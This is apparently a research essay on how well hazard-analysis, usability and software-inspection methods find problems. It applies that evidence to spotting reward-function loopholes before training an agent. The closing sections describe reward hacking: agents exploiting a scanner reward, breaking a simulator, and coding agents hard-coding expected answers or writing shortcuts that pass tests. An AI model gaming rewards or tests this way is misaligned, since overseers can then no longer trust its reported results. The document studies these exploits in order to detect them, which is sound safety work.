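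Some published case studies support the first part of the claim. Sulaman and colleagues summarise a comparison of STPA with the fault trees that engineers had used to certify a Japanese cargo spacecraft. STPA found all the causes in the fault trees, as well as others related to software and system design. They also describe an STPA analysis of a procedure for changing aircraft altitude over oceans, which produced 19 safety requirements that were missing from the official documents. Teikari also reports that, in some systems, STPA has found faults that older methods had missed.

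But Sulaman and colleagues point out that people involved in developing STPA had carried out the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. They knew STPA well and had reason to hope it would succeed. Analysts who apply the second method can also read the first analysis and may reuse its findings without meaning to, which makes it much easier to find everything on the earlier list.

Here is how the claim fares in four comparisons:

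| Comparison | Did STPA find everything the other method found? | Was STPA quicker? |
|---|---|---|
| Students, against FMEA | Not reported | No, it took 22 minutes longer |
| Collision avoidance, against FMEA | No, it missed 8 of 21 hazards | About the same |
| Fertilizer plant, against HAZOP | Not stated in Leveson's account | Yes, less than half the time |
| Cargo spacecraft, against fault trees | Yes | Not stated in Sulaman and colleagues' summary |

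The first two comparisons had appeared before the handbook came out in 2018, so "in every case" was already too strong. Leveson and Thomas could reply that some of the eight missing hazards might have turned up among STPA's causes. For example, the STPA list included false signals, and an attacker impersonating a measuring device is one possible cause of them. They could also reply that an expert would have done better. Both replies are reasonable, but if they can always be made, it is hard to see what result could count against the claim.

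By 2026 Leveson was more cautious about cost. She writes that STPA has proved cheaper than other standard methods in other industries, especially once analysts have some experience, but that researchers still need to compare its cost with HAZOP's. Her point about experience fits the student experiment, in which beginners were slower with STPA than with FMEA or fault trees. There is much better support for the more modest claim that STPA often finds things other methods miss. FMEA does too, at least in the collision avoidance study.

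### HAZOP against a list prepared in advance

HAZOP has also done worse than a quite different method. MacGregor's *Results Matter* starts from a review of 21 serious industrial accidents in the United States between 1998 and 2008, which killed 39 people and injured 282. The most common contributing factor was that safety reviews had failed to identify a credible cause. MacGregor argues that HAZOP is partly to blame and proposes replacing it with Process Flow Failure Modes (PFFM).

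In a HAZOP, the team normally starts with an empty worksheet so that the leader doesn't steer the discussion. In PFFM, one person fills in the possible causes before the meeting by following the flow of material through the drawings and asking what would happen if each component failed or an operator made a mistake. The team then goes through the list, works out the consequences and adds anything missing.

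MacGregor compared the two methods on three oil and gas facilities. Experienced leaders had already carried out a HAZOP of each, and whoever prepared the PFFM worksheets did not look at the HAZOP results.

| Facility | Causes from HAZOP | Causes from PFFM |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-oil facility | 58 | 93 |
| Natural gas well | 67 | 119 |
| Delayed coking unit | 688 | 1,470 |

The first two rows exclude duplicates, but the third, the total for HAZOP, probably includes some. A delayed coking unit heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. This one had 25 pumps and 11 pressure vessels.

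At the heavy-oil facility, the HAZOP team found about as many causes as PFFM in the first two sections (23 against 24, then 15 against 13), but far fewer in the third (18 against 46) and fourth (2 against 10). MacGregor suggests that the team was tired or running out of time. Tiredness would fit the complaint that HAZOP is tedious, but the pattern did not recur at the gas well, where the HAZOP team came closest to PFFM in the last section.

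The coking unit is the most informative case, because a full team reviewed it with each method. MacGregor counted 95 causes that only the HAZOP had found and 1,024 that only PFFM had found. PFFM covered about 86 per cent of the HAZOP's entries, while the HAZOP covered about 30 per cent of PFFM's.

Much of this difference probably comes from how the methods divide up causes, since splitting them more finely produces a higher count. PFFM has six separate questions about every stream that enters the facility, including whether its pressure or temperature might be too high or too low, and eight about unloading a tanker. A HAZOP team might cover several of these with one general entry, as the team at the gas well did when a section became unwieldy.

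The number of recommendations is a better guide to how useful the extra causes were. PFFM listed 782 more causes than the HAZOP for the same parts of the coking unit, but led to only 32 more recommendations (125 against 93). The causes that only the HAZOP found led to one recommendation for every 3.5 causes, compared with one for every nine for PFFM. According to MacGregor, these figures may understate PFFM's usefulness because the company had already acted on some of the HAZOP's recommendations, and because a single PFFM recommendation covered many valve changes that the HAZOP had listed separately.

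Even with these reservations, PFFM found problems that look important. The HAZOPs of two of the facilities did not consider fire. In the coking unit, the HAZOP team assumed that valves were in the positions shown on the drawings, while the PFFM team had somebody check them on site. MacGregor attributes many of the misses to HAZOP teams skipping parts of their own procedure, so a stricter HAZOP might have done much better. But a designer choosing a method should care how people use it in practice, and if experienced teams regularly skip steps, that is a fair criticism of HAZOP.

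The comparison of time is less convincing. MacGregor estimates that the PFFM meetings would have taken 10.1 days for the parts of the coking unit that both reviews covered, against 12 days for the HAZOP. But the estimate leaves out the time spent filling in the causes, redrawing the plant in a simpler form and checking the drawings on site. The better drawings could also have helped a HAZOP team.

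MacGregor then tries to estimate how many potential serious incidents HAZOP would miss. The calculation starts with 6,379 causes from MacGregor's own reviews in one year. It assumes that HAZOP would have missed 51 per cent of them, that 10 per cent of the missed causes could lead to a leak, and that 10 per cent of those have inadequate safeguards. The result is about 32 incidents. Both 10 per cent figures are guesses, and if each were 3 per cent, the result would be about three.

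MacGregor has also advocated PFFM since 2004 and runs an engineering firm, so the comparison is hardly neutral. Nobody outside the project seems to have checked the lists. But MacGregor does report what PFFM missed. At the heavy-oil facility, the HAZOP team found five causes that nobody could have worked out from the drawings. They involved where equipment was located, how often pipes were cleaned and some special maintenance problems. At the gas well, the team noticed that some methanol injection fittings were missing and raised the danger of forest fires and hail.

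Advocates of brainstorming would expect people who know a site to make findings like these, much as the warehouse worker knew that old boxes can carry two barcodes. MacGregor used only the PFFM worksheet in both cases, without a meeting, so the operators had no chance to add what they knew.

### The missing control group

HAZOP's heavy loss to PFFM is not necessarily a victory for What-If reviews, even though MacGregor describes PFFM as a structured what-if method. The same caution applies to MacGregor's earlier conference paper, *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012), which compares HAZOP with a "cold eyes" structured what-if method. MacGregor uses the same phrase for PFFM in *Results Matter* and describes that paper as an expansion of earlier work, so the two papers almost certainly concern the same method and don't count as two independent trials.

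PFFM is also very different from an ordinary What-If review, because it works through the plant component by component, with fixed questions for each type of stream and task. In some ways it is more structured than HAZOP, because the person preparing it can't move on when discussion stops, as a HAZOP team can. If MacGregor's results favour any general approach, it is careful preparation by one person working alone. Diehl and Stroebe's brainstorming experiments suggested something similar.

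None of these comparisons included a team that worked without a method, and neither did the hospital trial of SWIFT. The results also don't show that more structure brings more findings, because the methods differ in too many other ways. For example, analysts using STPA consider feedback, which could help them find more even if they did so in no particular order.

The trial had no unstructured team, so we can't tell how much any of the methods contributed. Even without being taught a method, seven students with the documents for an anti-lock braking system would have written down quite a few requirements in two hours. If they had found nearly as many as the STPA group, the diagrams and tables would have added little, but if they had found half as many, the extra training would look worthwhile.

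The Stuttgart experiment could have tested this by adding a fourth group and a fourth system, and giving each group one two-hour session with the documents but no procedure. That session would have had to come first, because students who have just learned STPA may keep looking for missing feedback even when nobody asks them to. But starting every group without a procedure would mix the effect of the method with the effect of practice, so separate groups of untrained students would have been better.

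## Do two teams find the same hazards?

The two analysts in Sulaman and colleagues' study might have listed different hazards even if they had used the same method. To tell whether the method caused the difference, researchers need to measure overlap, the share of one list that also appears in the other, for lists made with different methods and for lists made with the same method. Healthcare researchers have measured both.

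### One clinic, two methods

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared SWIFT with the healthcare version of FMEA (HFMEA) at a London service where pharmacists manage patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Patients have a blood test at a clinic every six to eight weeks to help the pharmacist set the dose.

The researchers formed two teams, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. None of the ten had used methods like these before. Both teams worked on the same day, with the same two facilitators and the same diagram of the service's tasks. The SWIFT team went first and had two hours to ask "what if" questions about each step. The HFMEA team had six hours, including half an hour for lunch. They worked out how each step could fail and why, then rated how likely and how severe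 each failure would be.

The SWIFT team listed 61 risks and the HFMEA team 72. Two of the researchers matched the lists independently. They agreed only moderately at first, so they added a category for partial matches, such as "unaware of patient transport needs" paired with a broader failure to identify patients' special requirements.

| Match in the other list | SWIFT's 61 risks | HFMEA's 72 risks |
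|---|---|---|
| Full | 17 (28%) | 16 (22%) |
| Partial | 11 (18%) | 14 (19%) |
| None | 33 (54%) | 42 (58%) |

The true overlap may be even lower, because the facilitators could have carried ideas from the first session into the second.

None of the HFMEA team's 12 highest-rated risks had a full match in the SWIFT list. Five had a partial match, and seven, including recording the wrong dose, had no match at all. So 42 per cent had at least a partial match, the same as for the whole HFMEA list. The SWIFT team was therefore no better or worse at finding the risks that the HFMEA team considered serious than at finding the rest.

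The HFMEA team's longer list also took much more work, 27.5 person-hours against 10 for SWIFT, excluding lunch and the facilitators' time, though some of its time went on ratings. Potts and colleagues still judge SWIFT less effective, partly because they report that only HFMEA participants learned of new hazards. Their own table of questionnaire answers contradicts this, since all five SWIFT participants said they had learned of new hazards.

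### What both teams missed

Potts and colleagues also compared the lists with earlier investigations of the service, including analyses of past incidents, staff interviews and governance board meetings. The investigations had identified communication with other health services, especially family doctors, as a key problem, but both teams' lists largely omitted it. The task diagram covered only what the service directly controlled, so it left out what happened when patients moved between organisations.

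The diagram doesn't explain every omission. Neither team mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although taking blood was part of the clinic's work. The HFMEA team discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the topic aside because it didn't fit the procedure. Only a narrow version, about explaining a new dose, reached the final list. Advocates of free brainstorming could fairly cite this as a case where structure hindered the team.

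These omissions also show why agreement is weak evidence that a list is complete. Two teams analysing the parcel robot with the same four elements could produce identical lists and both overlook the scanner's position.

### Two teams, one method

Potts and colleagues, too, had only one team for each method. *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010) describes in full an earlier study that kept the method constant. Two teams of seven from the same London hospital trust applied ordinary FMEA to the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys and hearing. Each team included at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, and held four 90-minute meetings. Both teams had the same instructions, facilitators, and start and end points for the process.

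The teams drew similar diagrams and listed 50 possible failures each, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Shebl reports this as 17 per cent of the combined total of 100, a measure on which two identical lists would score only 50 per cent. It is clearer to compare the 17 with the 50 on each list, which gives 34 per cent. Even this may overstate the agreement, because some of the matches were loose. For example, Shebl matched a failure to check the results of a bacterial culture on one list with a failure to send the sample on the other.

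The teams had no failures in common among their top five. The second team also gave much higher risk scores. If the trust had acted on every failure that scored at least 168, it would have addressed three from the first team's list and 34 from the second's.

The table below compares this result with those for different methods. For Sulaman and colleagues' comparison of STPA and FMEA, it uses the stricter count of matches.

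| Comparison | Methods | Share of each list found in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Shebl | FMEA and FMEA | 34% and 34% |
| Potts and colleagues, full matches only | SWIFT and HFMEA | 28% and 22% |
| Potts and colleagues, partial matches counted as half | SWIFT and HFMEA | 37% and 32% |
| Sulaman and colleagues | STPA and FMEA | 50% and 62% |

Two teams using the same method agreed about as much as the SWIFT and HFMEA teams did, and less than the two analysts who used STPA and FMEA. The studies covered different systems and matched findings in different ways, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the results make it hard to attribute the low overlap at the warfarin clinic mainly to the choice of method.

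A second study, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), checked the two antibiotic lists against incidents that hospital staff had reported over three years. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59 per cent) were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine involved omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the database. In the remaining two, somebody had prescribed the wrong route for the drug. One team had listed giving the drug by the wrong route, but not prescribing it, so a more lenient matcher might have counted these two as matches.

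Surprisingly, 14 healthcare professionals didn't list omitted doses. Applying the HAZOP guide word NO to "the nurse gives the drug" leads immediately to that hazard. But this is easy to say in hindsight, and nobody gave the same task to a HAZOP team.

The incident database is also an imperfect benchmark. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which reporting systems picked up only about 6 per cent of the adverse events that researchers found in patients' records. The 59 per cent therefore measures how well the teams anticipated what staff report, which may differ from what goes wrong. A medical consultant who read the lists noticed that they also omitted other hazards, such as failing to check for allergies.

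### The evaluator effect

Usability specialists, who look for features of software that confuse its users, call this kind of disagreement the evaluator effect. They usually measure it by "any-two agreement", the number of problems that both evaluators found divided by the number that at least one of them found. Shebl's teams found 83 different failures in total and had 17 in common, so their any-two agreement was 20 per cent.

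That figure is fairly ordinary. *The evaluator effect*, a review by Hertzum and Jacobsen, covers eleven studies of three common methods and reports average agreement between 5 and 65 per cent. Both experienced evaluators and novices disagreed, and no method was consistently better than the others. *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, Sauro's later review of 33 results, found a median of 27 per cent. The lowest figure, 4 per cent, came from a study in which four teams assessed a desktop calendar. They reported 162 problems, and only one was on all four lists.

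Some of this disagreement arises because evaluators see different things. In Sauro's review, median agreement rose to 59 per cent when evaluators watched the same users, though a later update, MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?*, puts it at 48 per cent. Reward designers could similarly show every reviewer the same simulator recordings, but this would limit reviewers to behaviour already recorded, and there may not be much of it before training.

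A single evaluator misses many problems, even when everyone watches the same recordings. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, had four evaluators watch the same four sessions. Of the 93 problems they found, 20 per cent were detected by all four evaluators and 46 per cent by only one. Agreement was better on severe problems, with 41 per cent detected by all four and 22 per cent by only one. Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014), in *What you get is what you see*, gave recorded sessions to experienced professionals. In a group of nine, each person reported on average 33 per cent of the problems the group found. Each person's true recall was probably lower, since all nine may have missed some problems.

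### Three explanations for low overlap

Low overlap could come from the methods, the people or the sheer number of hazards. Each explanation makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Methods draw attention to different hazards | Teams using the same method overlap more than teams using different ones | Assign several teams to each method at random |
| People notice what their experience has taught them | Teams with similar experience overlap more, whatever their method | Use each method with several kinds of team |
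| There are many hazards, and each team lists only some of them | Overlap is low even between similar teams using the same method, but rises if they have more time or a smaller target | Vary the length of the session or the size of the target |

The evidence for the first explanation is weak, since agreement is often poor within a single method. The second is clearly at least partly right. In Shebl's study, the team with a laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a separate step, while the team with four pharmacists included two separate pharmacy reviews. But Potts and colleagues matched their teams by profession and still found little overlap, so profession can't fully explain the differences.

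The third explanation is that the lists could differ by chance, even if the teams had the same skill and outlook. Suppose there were 150 possible failures in the antibiotic process and each team picked 50 at random. Each failure on the first list would have a one-in-three chance of being on the second, so the teams would share about 17, which is the number Shebl counted. This doesn't prove that there were 150, because some failures are much easier to think of than others. Potts and colleagues use similar reasoning to estimate that the warfarin service had 190 risks in total.

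The results for individual clinic tasks also suggest that when there are many possible risks, each team finds only a small share of them. For the blood test, a narrow task, each team listed five risks, and four on each list had a full match on the other. For scheduling appointments, which can go wrong in many ways, the teams listed 5 and 13 risks and had no full matches. These numbers are small, and the teams may have agreed more on the blood test because it was more familiar.

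The simplest useful experiment on the parcel robot would have four teams, two using guide words and two brainstorming freely. That gives two pairs of teams with the same method and four pairs with different methods. If overlap averaged 60 per cent within methods and 30 per cent between them, method would seem to influence which hazards a team finds. If overlap were about 30 per cent in both cases, the experimenters would have to vary the people and the time to find out why it was so low. In practice they would need more than four teams, because one unusually able team affects three of the six pairs.

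Researchers comparing the two methods would have to account for list length, because a longer list will match more of another team's findings even if its writers are no better at spotting loopholes.

Asking the same team to repeat its analysis would help separate stable differences between people from chance. Shebl considered something similar for the risk scores, but the participants couldn't spare the time, and they might have learned from the first attempt. With reward functions, experimenters could reduce this learning effect by giving the team a second function of similar difficulty.

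### Pooling several reviews

When two teams' findings overlap little, a single review misses many loopholes, so a second review is more valuable. If each team independently finds a third of the loopholes, two teams find 56 per cent between them, three find 70 per cent and four find 80 per cent. Real gains will usually be smaller, because teams tend to find the same obvious loopholes.

The warfarin study suggests that a short extra review can be worth the time. If the clinic had already done the HFMEA, the SWIFT session would have added 33 risks that did not even partly match any the HFMEA had found, for 10 more hours of participants' time. That is 3.3 new risks an hour, compared with 2.6 an hour for the HFMEA. This result supports adding a second review more strongly than it supports using a different method for that review.

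MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* warns that even a strong evaluator won't consistently find many problems on every interface, which is a reason not to rely on the best reviewer alone. Several small reviews also avoid some of the waiting for turns that held back Diehl and Stroebe's brainstorming groups.

The reviews should have different starting points as well as different participants. For the parcel robot, one person could apply guide words to the formula while another explores the simulator and a third talks to warehouse staff. Potts and colleagues recommend combining several methods with evidence from past incidents. They also advise teams to record issues that seem out of scope and review them regularly. This would have preserved the HFMEA team's discussion of patients' understanding.

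Pooling full-scale reviews takes a lot of staff time. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) quotes an estimate from *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?* (Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber, 2012) that a typical healthcare FMEA takes 96 hours of staff time, based on eight people attending eight 90-minute meetings. Two such FMEAs would take 192 hours. Nine sessions as short as the SWIFT one would take 90 hours, not counting the facilitators' time or the work of preparing a diagram.

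Somebody also has to merge the lists and check the findings. Suppose the parcel robot has 20 real loopholes, and each reviewer independently finds ten of them and adds ten unique false alarms. Half the findings on each list are real, a precision of 50 per cent. Four reviewers together find about 19 of the loopholes, but their combined list has about 59 findings, so its precision is 32 per cent. The fourth reviewer adds about one new loophole and ten false alarms.

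Adding another team may still be worthwhile if false alarms are easy to dismiss. A designer can limit the effort by checking the findings after each review and stopping when the latest review adds few real loopholes. This rule is risky if every team works from the same diagram, because the teams may all miss the same loopholes and the designer may stop too early.

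## Does a procedure beat unguided reading? Software inspection experiments

In a software inspection, several people read a document and list its faults before anyone builds on it. Software engineers have run experiments that the hazard researchers did not, giving some readers a procedure and others none. They score all the readers against a list of faults already known to be in the document, so they can measure recall, which wasn't possible in the Stuttgart student experiment.

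### Ad hoc reading, checklists and scenarios

The best-known experiment is by Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*. They asked 48 graduate students to inspect requirements documents, which set out what a piece of software must do. One described a water-level monitor for a steam generator in 24 pages and had 42 known faults, and the other described a car's cruise control in 31 pages and had 26. Some of these faults were in the original documents, and the researchers accidentally introduced the rest while adapting the format.

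The students worked in teams of three, and each team inspected both documents. The members first read alone for up to two hours, then met for up to two hours to agree a list. There were three methods:

- Ad hoc readers got a list of eight general kinds of fault, such as missing functions and ambiguous information, and looked for all of them.
- Checklist readers also got detailed questions taken from industrial checklists, for example about what happens if input arrives faster than the program can process it.
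- Scenario readers each followed step-by-step instructions for one class of fault. One team member looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company. The table shows the average share of known faults that a team found.

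| Method | Water level, students | Cruise control, students | Water level, professionals | Cruise control, professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | 43% | 31% | 24% | 27% |
| Checklist | 41% | 24% | 17% | 15% |
| Scenarios | 57% | 45% | 43% | 33% |

Scenarios had the best results in every column. On the water-level document, student teams found about 24 of the 42 faults with scenarios and 18 without a procedure.

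Porter and Votta report an improvement from 35 to 51 per cent for students and from 21 to 38 per cent for professionals, but the lower figure in each pair combines ad hoc and checklist teams. Ad hoc teams alone averaged 37 per cent among students and 26 per cent among professionals, so the gains over unguided reading were about 14 and 12 percentage points. These gains are still substantial, although the professionals carried out only four inspections with each method.

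Surprisingly, student teams using checklists did no better than ad hoc teams, and professional teams using them did significantly worse than ad hoc teams. This is a warning for anyone who plans to give reward designers a long list of questions. Porter and Votta argue that general questions don't help much unless readers also have a concrete way to answer them.

Even the ad hoc teams had some guidance from the list of eight kinds of fault, so their method was a little like a What-If review with a few categories. A team with no prompts might have done worse, in which case the experiment understates what a procedure can add.

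### Faults outside the scenarios

Prompts might make people overlook whatever the prompts leave out. The scenarios were a good test of this because they covered fewer than half of the known faults. Among students, scenario readers found more of the faults their instructions covered than ad hoc and checklist readers did, and about as many of the remaining faults.

The design has two weaknesses. Porter and colleagues feared that anyone who had learned a scenario would keep using it, so teams that started with scenarios had to use them for both documents. Porter and Votta admit that they can't tell whether these teams were simply more able. The same researchers compiled the list of faults and wrote the scenarios, so they could have favoured faults they knew were there. But the scenarios missed more than half of the faults, so they can't have been very closely tailored to the list.

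The team meetings didn't help. When student teams met to discuss the water-level document, they found about two new faults on average but left out about three that a member had already found. Porter and Votta suggest that some readers let others talk them out of a fault, and that some forgot what they had seen. This result, like Diehl and Stroebe's on brainstorming, is a reason to collect each reviewer's written list rather than rely on the faults a team agrees on in a meeting.

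### The replications

Other researchers repeated the experiment, with mixed results. *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) used materials from the original team and found no evidence that scenarios worked better, but it confirmed that meetings added nothing.

*Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) summarises this study, which took place at Bari in Italy, and the others. The last three rows of the table concern perspective-based reading, a related method in which each reader takes the point of view of someone who will use the document.

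| Study | Participants | Compared with | Result for the guided method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, 1995 | 48 students | Ad hoc and checklist | Better |
| Lucent | 18 professionals | Ad hoc and checklist | Better |
| Bari | 30, at a university | Ad hoc and checklist | No significant advantage |
| Strathclyde | 50, at a university | Checklist | Better on cruise control only |
| Linköping | 24, at a university | Checklist | No significant advantage |
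| NASA | 25 professionals | Usual technique | Better for teams, mixed for individuals |
| Kaiserslautern | 51, at a university | Ad hoc | Better |
| Maryland, 1998 | 66, at a university | Ad hoc | Better |

In the first five studies, scenarios were clearly more effective only when Porter and Votta ran the experiment. The Strathclyde and Linköping studies compared scenarios only with a checklist, the weakest method in the original experiment, and scenarios did better on just one document out of four. These experiments were small, so a modest advantage might not have reached statistical significance, but the results give little reason to expect a gain of 14 percentage points every time.

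Regnell and colleagues also describe a meta-analysis by Hayes of the first five studies. The effect sizes varied so much that an average would be misleading. Hayes suggested that the American studies did better because their participants knew the notation better and because cruise control was more common in American cars than in European ones. Neither explanation could be tested with the data available. If Hayes is right about the notation, a procedure for reading reward functions may work well only for people who can already read the code comfortably.

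### Reading as a tester, designer or user

Basili, Green and colleagues tested the perspective-based method on NASA software developers in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*. Each developer read the document as a tester, a designer or a user. While reading, testers had to write tests for every requirement, designers had to draft a high-level design, and users had to draft a manual.

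The tester's instructions adapt easily to the parcel robot. Given the rule "+10 whenever the scanner reads a barcode", a tester has to write down a few inputs and the reward each should produce. One obvious test is to scan the same parcel twice. The tester then has to decide whether the total reward should be 10 or 20, which makes the loophole hard to miss.

In Basili and colleagues' experiment, developers first read documents with their usual technique, then learned the new one and applied it to different documents. Some documents described everyday systems, a cash machine and a parking garage, and others came from NASA's own work on flight software. Individual developers found significantly more defects with the new method on the everyday documents but not on NASA's, perhaps because their usual technique had evolved over years of reading similar ones.

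Everyone used the new method second, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Basili and colleagues considered a control group but rejected it, partly because they had too few volunteers and partly because its members wouldn't have learned anything useful. Reversing the order would have risked the same carry-over that Porter and colleagues feared.

The 1998 Maryland study, like the NASA one, suggests that procedures help least where readers already have good habits. Readers with low or medium experience found significantly more defects with a perspective than without, but highly experienced readers didn't. The researchers used a lenient threshold for significance here, so the result is only suggestive. It fits Luo and Toubia's finding that examples helped novices and hindered experts.

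All three perspective-based trials in the table used the same cash-machine and parking-garage documents, so they are less independent than they look. The method may also suit those two documents unusually well.

### Time, overlap or the procedure itself?

Readers who follow a procedure may do better because they spend longer reading. This probably doesn't explain the original scenario results, since every reader had the same two-hour limit. Extra reading time is a more plausible explanation for the perspective-based reading results. In the 1998 Maryland study, readers using perspectives found more defects but were less productive, which suggests they took longer. In Trondheim, 48 people used either the NASA version of the method or one with more detailed instructions. The more detailed instructions made people read for longer and report fewer possible defects, and didn't improve their detection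 rate.

Dividing the work could also explain the advantage, because readers with different jobs should duplicate less of each other's work. Suppose the parcel robot has 20 loopholes and each of three reviewers finds five. If they search independently, they find between 11 and 12 different loopholes on average. If their findings don't overlap, they find 15, or about 30 per cent more, even though each reviewer still finds only five. The student teams in the original experiment found about 40 per cent more faults with scenarios than with ad hoc reading, so less overlap could in principle account for much of that gain.

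The results on NASA's flight documents seem to support this explanation. Perspectives didn't significantly help individuals there, but they did help simulated teams, which Basili and colleagues formed by pooling the lists of a tester, a designer and a user. However, the team result could also come from each reader improving slightly, by too little to show up in individual results.

Regnell and colleagues tested more directly whether readers with different perspectives find different defects. They divided 30 students into three groups of ten, one for each perspective, and found no significant difference in which defects the groups found or in how many they found per hour. A simulation indicated that 30 students were enough to reveal fairly small differences. The Kaiserslautern study also found that readers with different perspectives detected five classes of defect at similar rates. Regnell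 and colleagues conclude that several perspectives may cover no more defects than one, although better-designed perspectives might differ more.

Less overlap also can't explain why individual readers improved, as they did at Maryland and Kaiserslautern and on the everyday documents at NASA. Either the step-by-step instructions or simply having a narrower job could have helped them.

Lanubile and Calefato (2004), in *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, gave 43 graduate students either full reading scenarios or short checklists written for the same perspectives, so that only the active guidance would differ. They found no evidence that the guidance made readers more effective or efficient, and the students preferred the checklists.

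Much of the benefit therefore plausibly comes from giving each reader a narrower job, which takes little effort. One reviewer could take the scan event and another the end of the episode, each with a few questions. But none of the experiments in the table included readers who had a narrow job and no prompts, so we can't tell whether the questions are necessary.

### Security threat modelling

In threat modelling, engineers study a software design and list the ways an attacker could misuse it. This is closer to looking for reward loopholes in one respect, because attackers and training both tend to find weaknesses that ordinary use might never reveal. Microsoft developed a popular method called STRIDE, whose letters stand for six kinds of threat, from spoofing to elevation of privilege. These work rather like guide words.

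Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students apply STRIDE, and measured valid threats per hour, incorrect threats and overlooked threats, all of which matter to a reward designer. Porter and Votta report how many real faults each method found but not how many false alarms, so their scenarios could have better recall than ad hoc reading but worse precision. Scandariato and colleagues studied only STRIDE, so we can't tell from their results whether it beats reading without a method. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compares only two versions of STRIDE.

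Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, compared two procedures in industry. One group considered risk from the start, and the other left it until the end. The groups were equally productive and discovered high-priority threats equally early. But the group that considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats and worked out detailed attacks. The other group found more medium and low-priority threats and finished early, so some of the difference may come from time spent. Procedures with similar productivity can still produce lists of very different value, which a count of findings would not show. A reward designer could likewise start by asking which behaviour would earn the most points.

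### Requirements documents and reward functions

A requirements document resembles a written reward function more closely than a chemical plant does. Many of a plant's hazards come from corrosion, worn valves and other physical conditions that the drawings may not show. The faults in a requirements document are mostly faults in what somebody wrote or forgot to write, and a reader can often confirm one at a desk. Several of the general kinds of fault that Porter and Votta used also fit the parcel robot:

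| Kind of fault | Example in the parcel robot's reward function |
|---|---|
| Missing functionality | Nothing checks whether the robot put the parcel in the bay |
| Missing environment | Nothing mentions that people reuse boxes with old labels |
| Ambiguous information | "Contact" covers both a harmless knock and a crash into a person |
| Incorrect functionality | A sign error pays the robot for delay |

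The two documents in the original experiment also described control systems that respond to sensor readings, largely in a formal notation, so reading them was much like reading reward code.

However, a reward function can be complete, consistent and clear and still have a loophole. "+10 whenever the scanner reads a barcode" is unambiguous. To find the waving exploit, a reader has to imagine what a robot could do to collect those points, not just check that the text makes sense. Sometimes the reader also needs facts about the environment, such as that the targets in CoastRunners reappear.

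The lists of known faults also differ from anything a reward designer will face. Basili and colleagues planted the defects in their documents, and for the NASA documents they chose errors common in that kind of work, which experienced readers would likely expect. The faults in the original experiment occurred naturally, but they were listed only because the researchers had noticed them while reading. The Linköping team later added more. A fault that no reader could find would not be on any of these lists, so it couldn't lower anyone's recall.

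A trained agent finds loopholes that nobody planted, by trying things rather than by reading. A team that spots half the faults in a requirements document may therefore spot a much smaller share of the loopholes that an agent would find in training. The ranking of the methods could also change, because a procedure built around familiar kinds of mistake has an advantage when the mistakes on the list are familiar. When the StarCraft agents could no longer farm shields, they broke the simulator, and even a careful reading of the reward function would not have revealed that bug.

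## Exploits found by trained agents as the reference list

In the inspection experiments, researchers scored readers against faults that people had already found. To compare methods for finding reward loopholes, researchers could instead train agents on the reward function, collect the exploits the agents find, and score each method by how many of those exploits its users had listed beforehand.

Designers list loopholes to anticipate what agents will exploit in training, so the exploits that trained agents find seem a natural reference for checking those lists. An exploit that an agent has used is also hard to dismiss as far-fetched. But agents find only some of the loopholes, and which ones they find depends on how capable they are and how long they train.

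### From training runs to a list of loopholes

The proposal has six steps:

1. Every team hands in its findings, and from then on nobody changes the reward function.
2. Researchers train many agents on it, with several algorithms, several levels of capability and several random seeds (numbers that fix the chance events in a run).
3. They log a separate measure of the intended outcome, which never enters the reward. For the parcel robot, this could be the number of undamaged parcels in the bay.
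4. They flag runs in which the reward rises while the outcome falls or stays flat.
5. People examine the flagged runs and confirm that the agent is using an exploit.
6. They trace each exploit to the defect that allowed it, and add that defect to the reference list.

Tracing exploits to their loopholes matters because several exploits can share one loophole. The parcel robot might wave one parcel at the scanner in one run and carry delivered parcels back out in another, but both exploit the reward for repeated reads, so the list should contain a single entry for them.

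Training enough agents takes a lot of processor time. Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 hours on their 325 runs, which covered only two loopholes and fairly small models. Repeats are still necessary because the timing of hacking varies between runs. When they used five runs of a training recipe to estimate when hacking would typically take over in five more runs of the same recipe, the estimate was off by 24 per cent on average. A researcher who trains one agent and stops slightly early could easily miss an exploit.

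*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) shows the value of a separate outcome measure. Researchers trained a language model against deliberately weakened checking programs, and an exact checker scored every attempt without influencing training. With one of the weakened checkers, the training score ended at 0.940, while the exact checker's score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

The outcome measure can share the reward's weaknesses, though. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents programming problems and some of the tests, and held back the rest to catch cheating. In three cases, Anthropic's Claude Code wrote a shortcut that didn't solve the general problem but passed both sets of tests, because the test cases were poorly distributed. Some agents also wrote the expected answers into their code and still failed the visible tests. A researcher who looked only at high-scoring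 runs would miss these failed attempts, even though they point to a real loophole.

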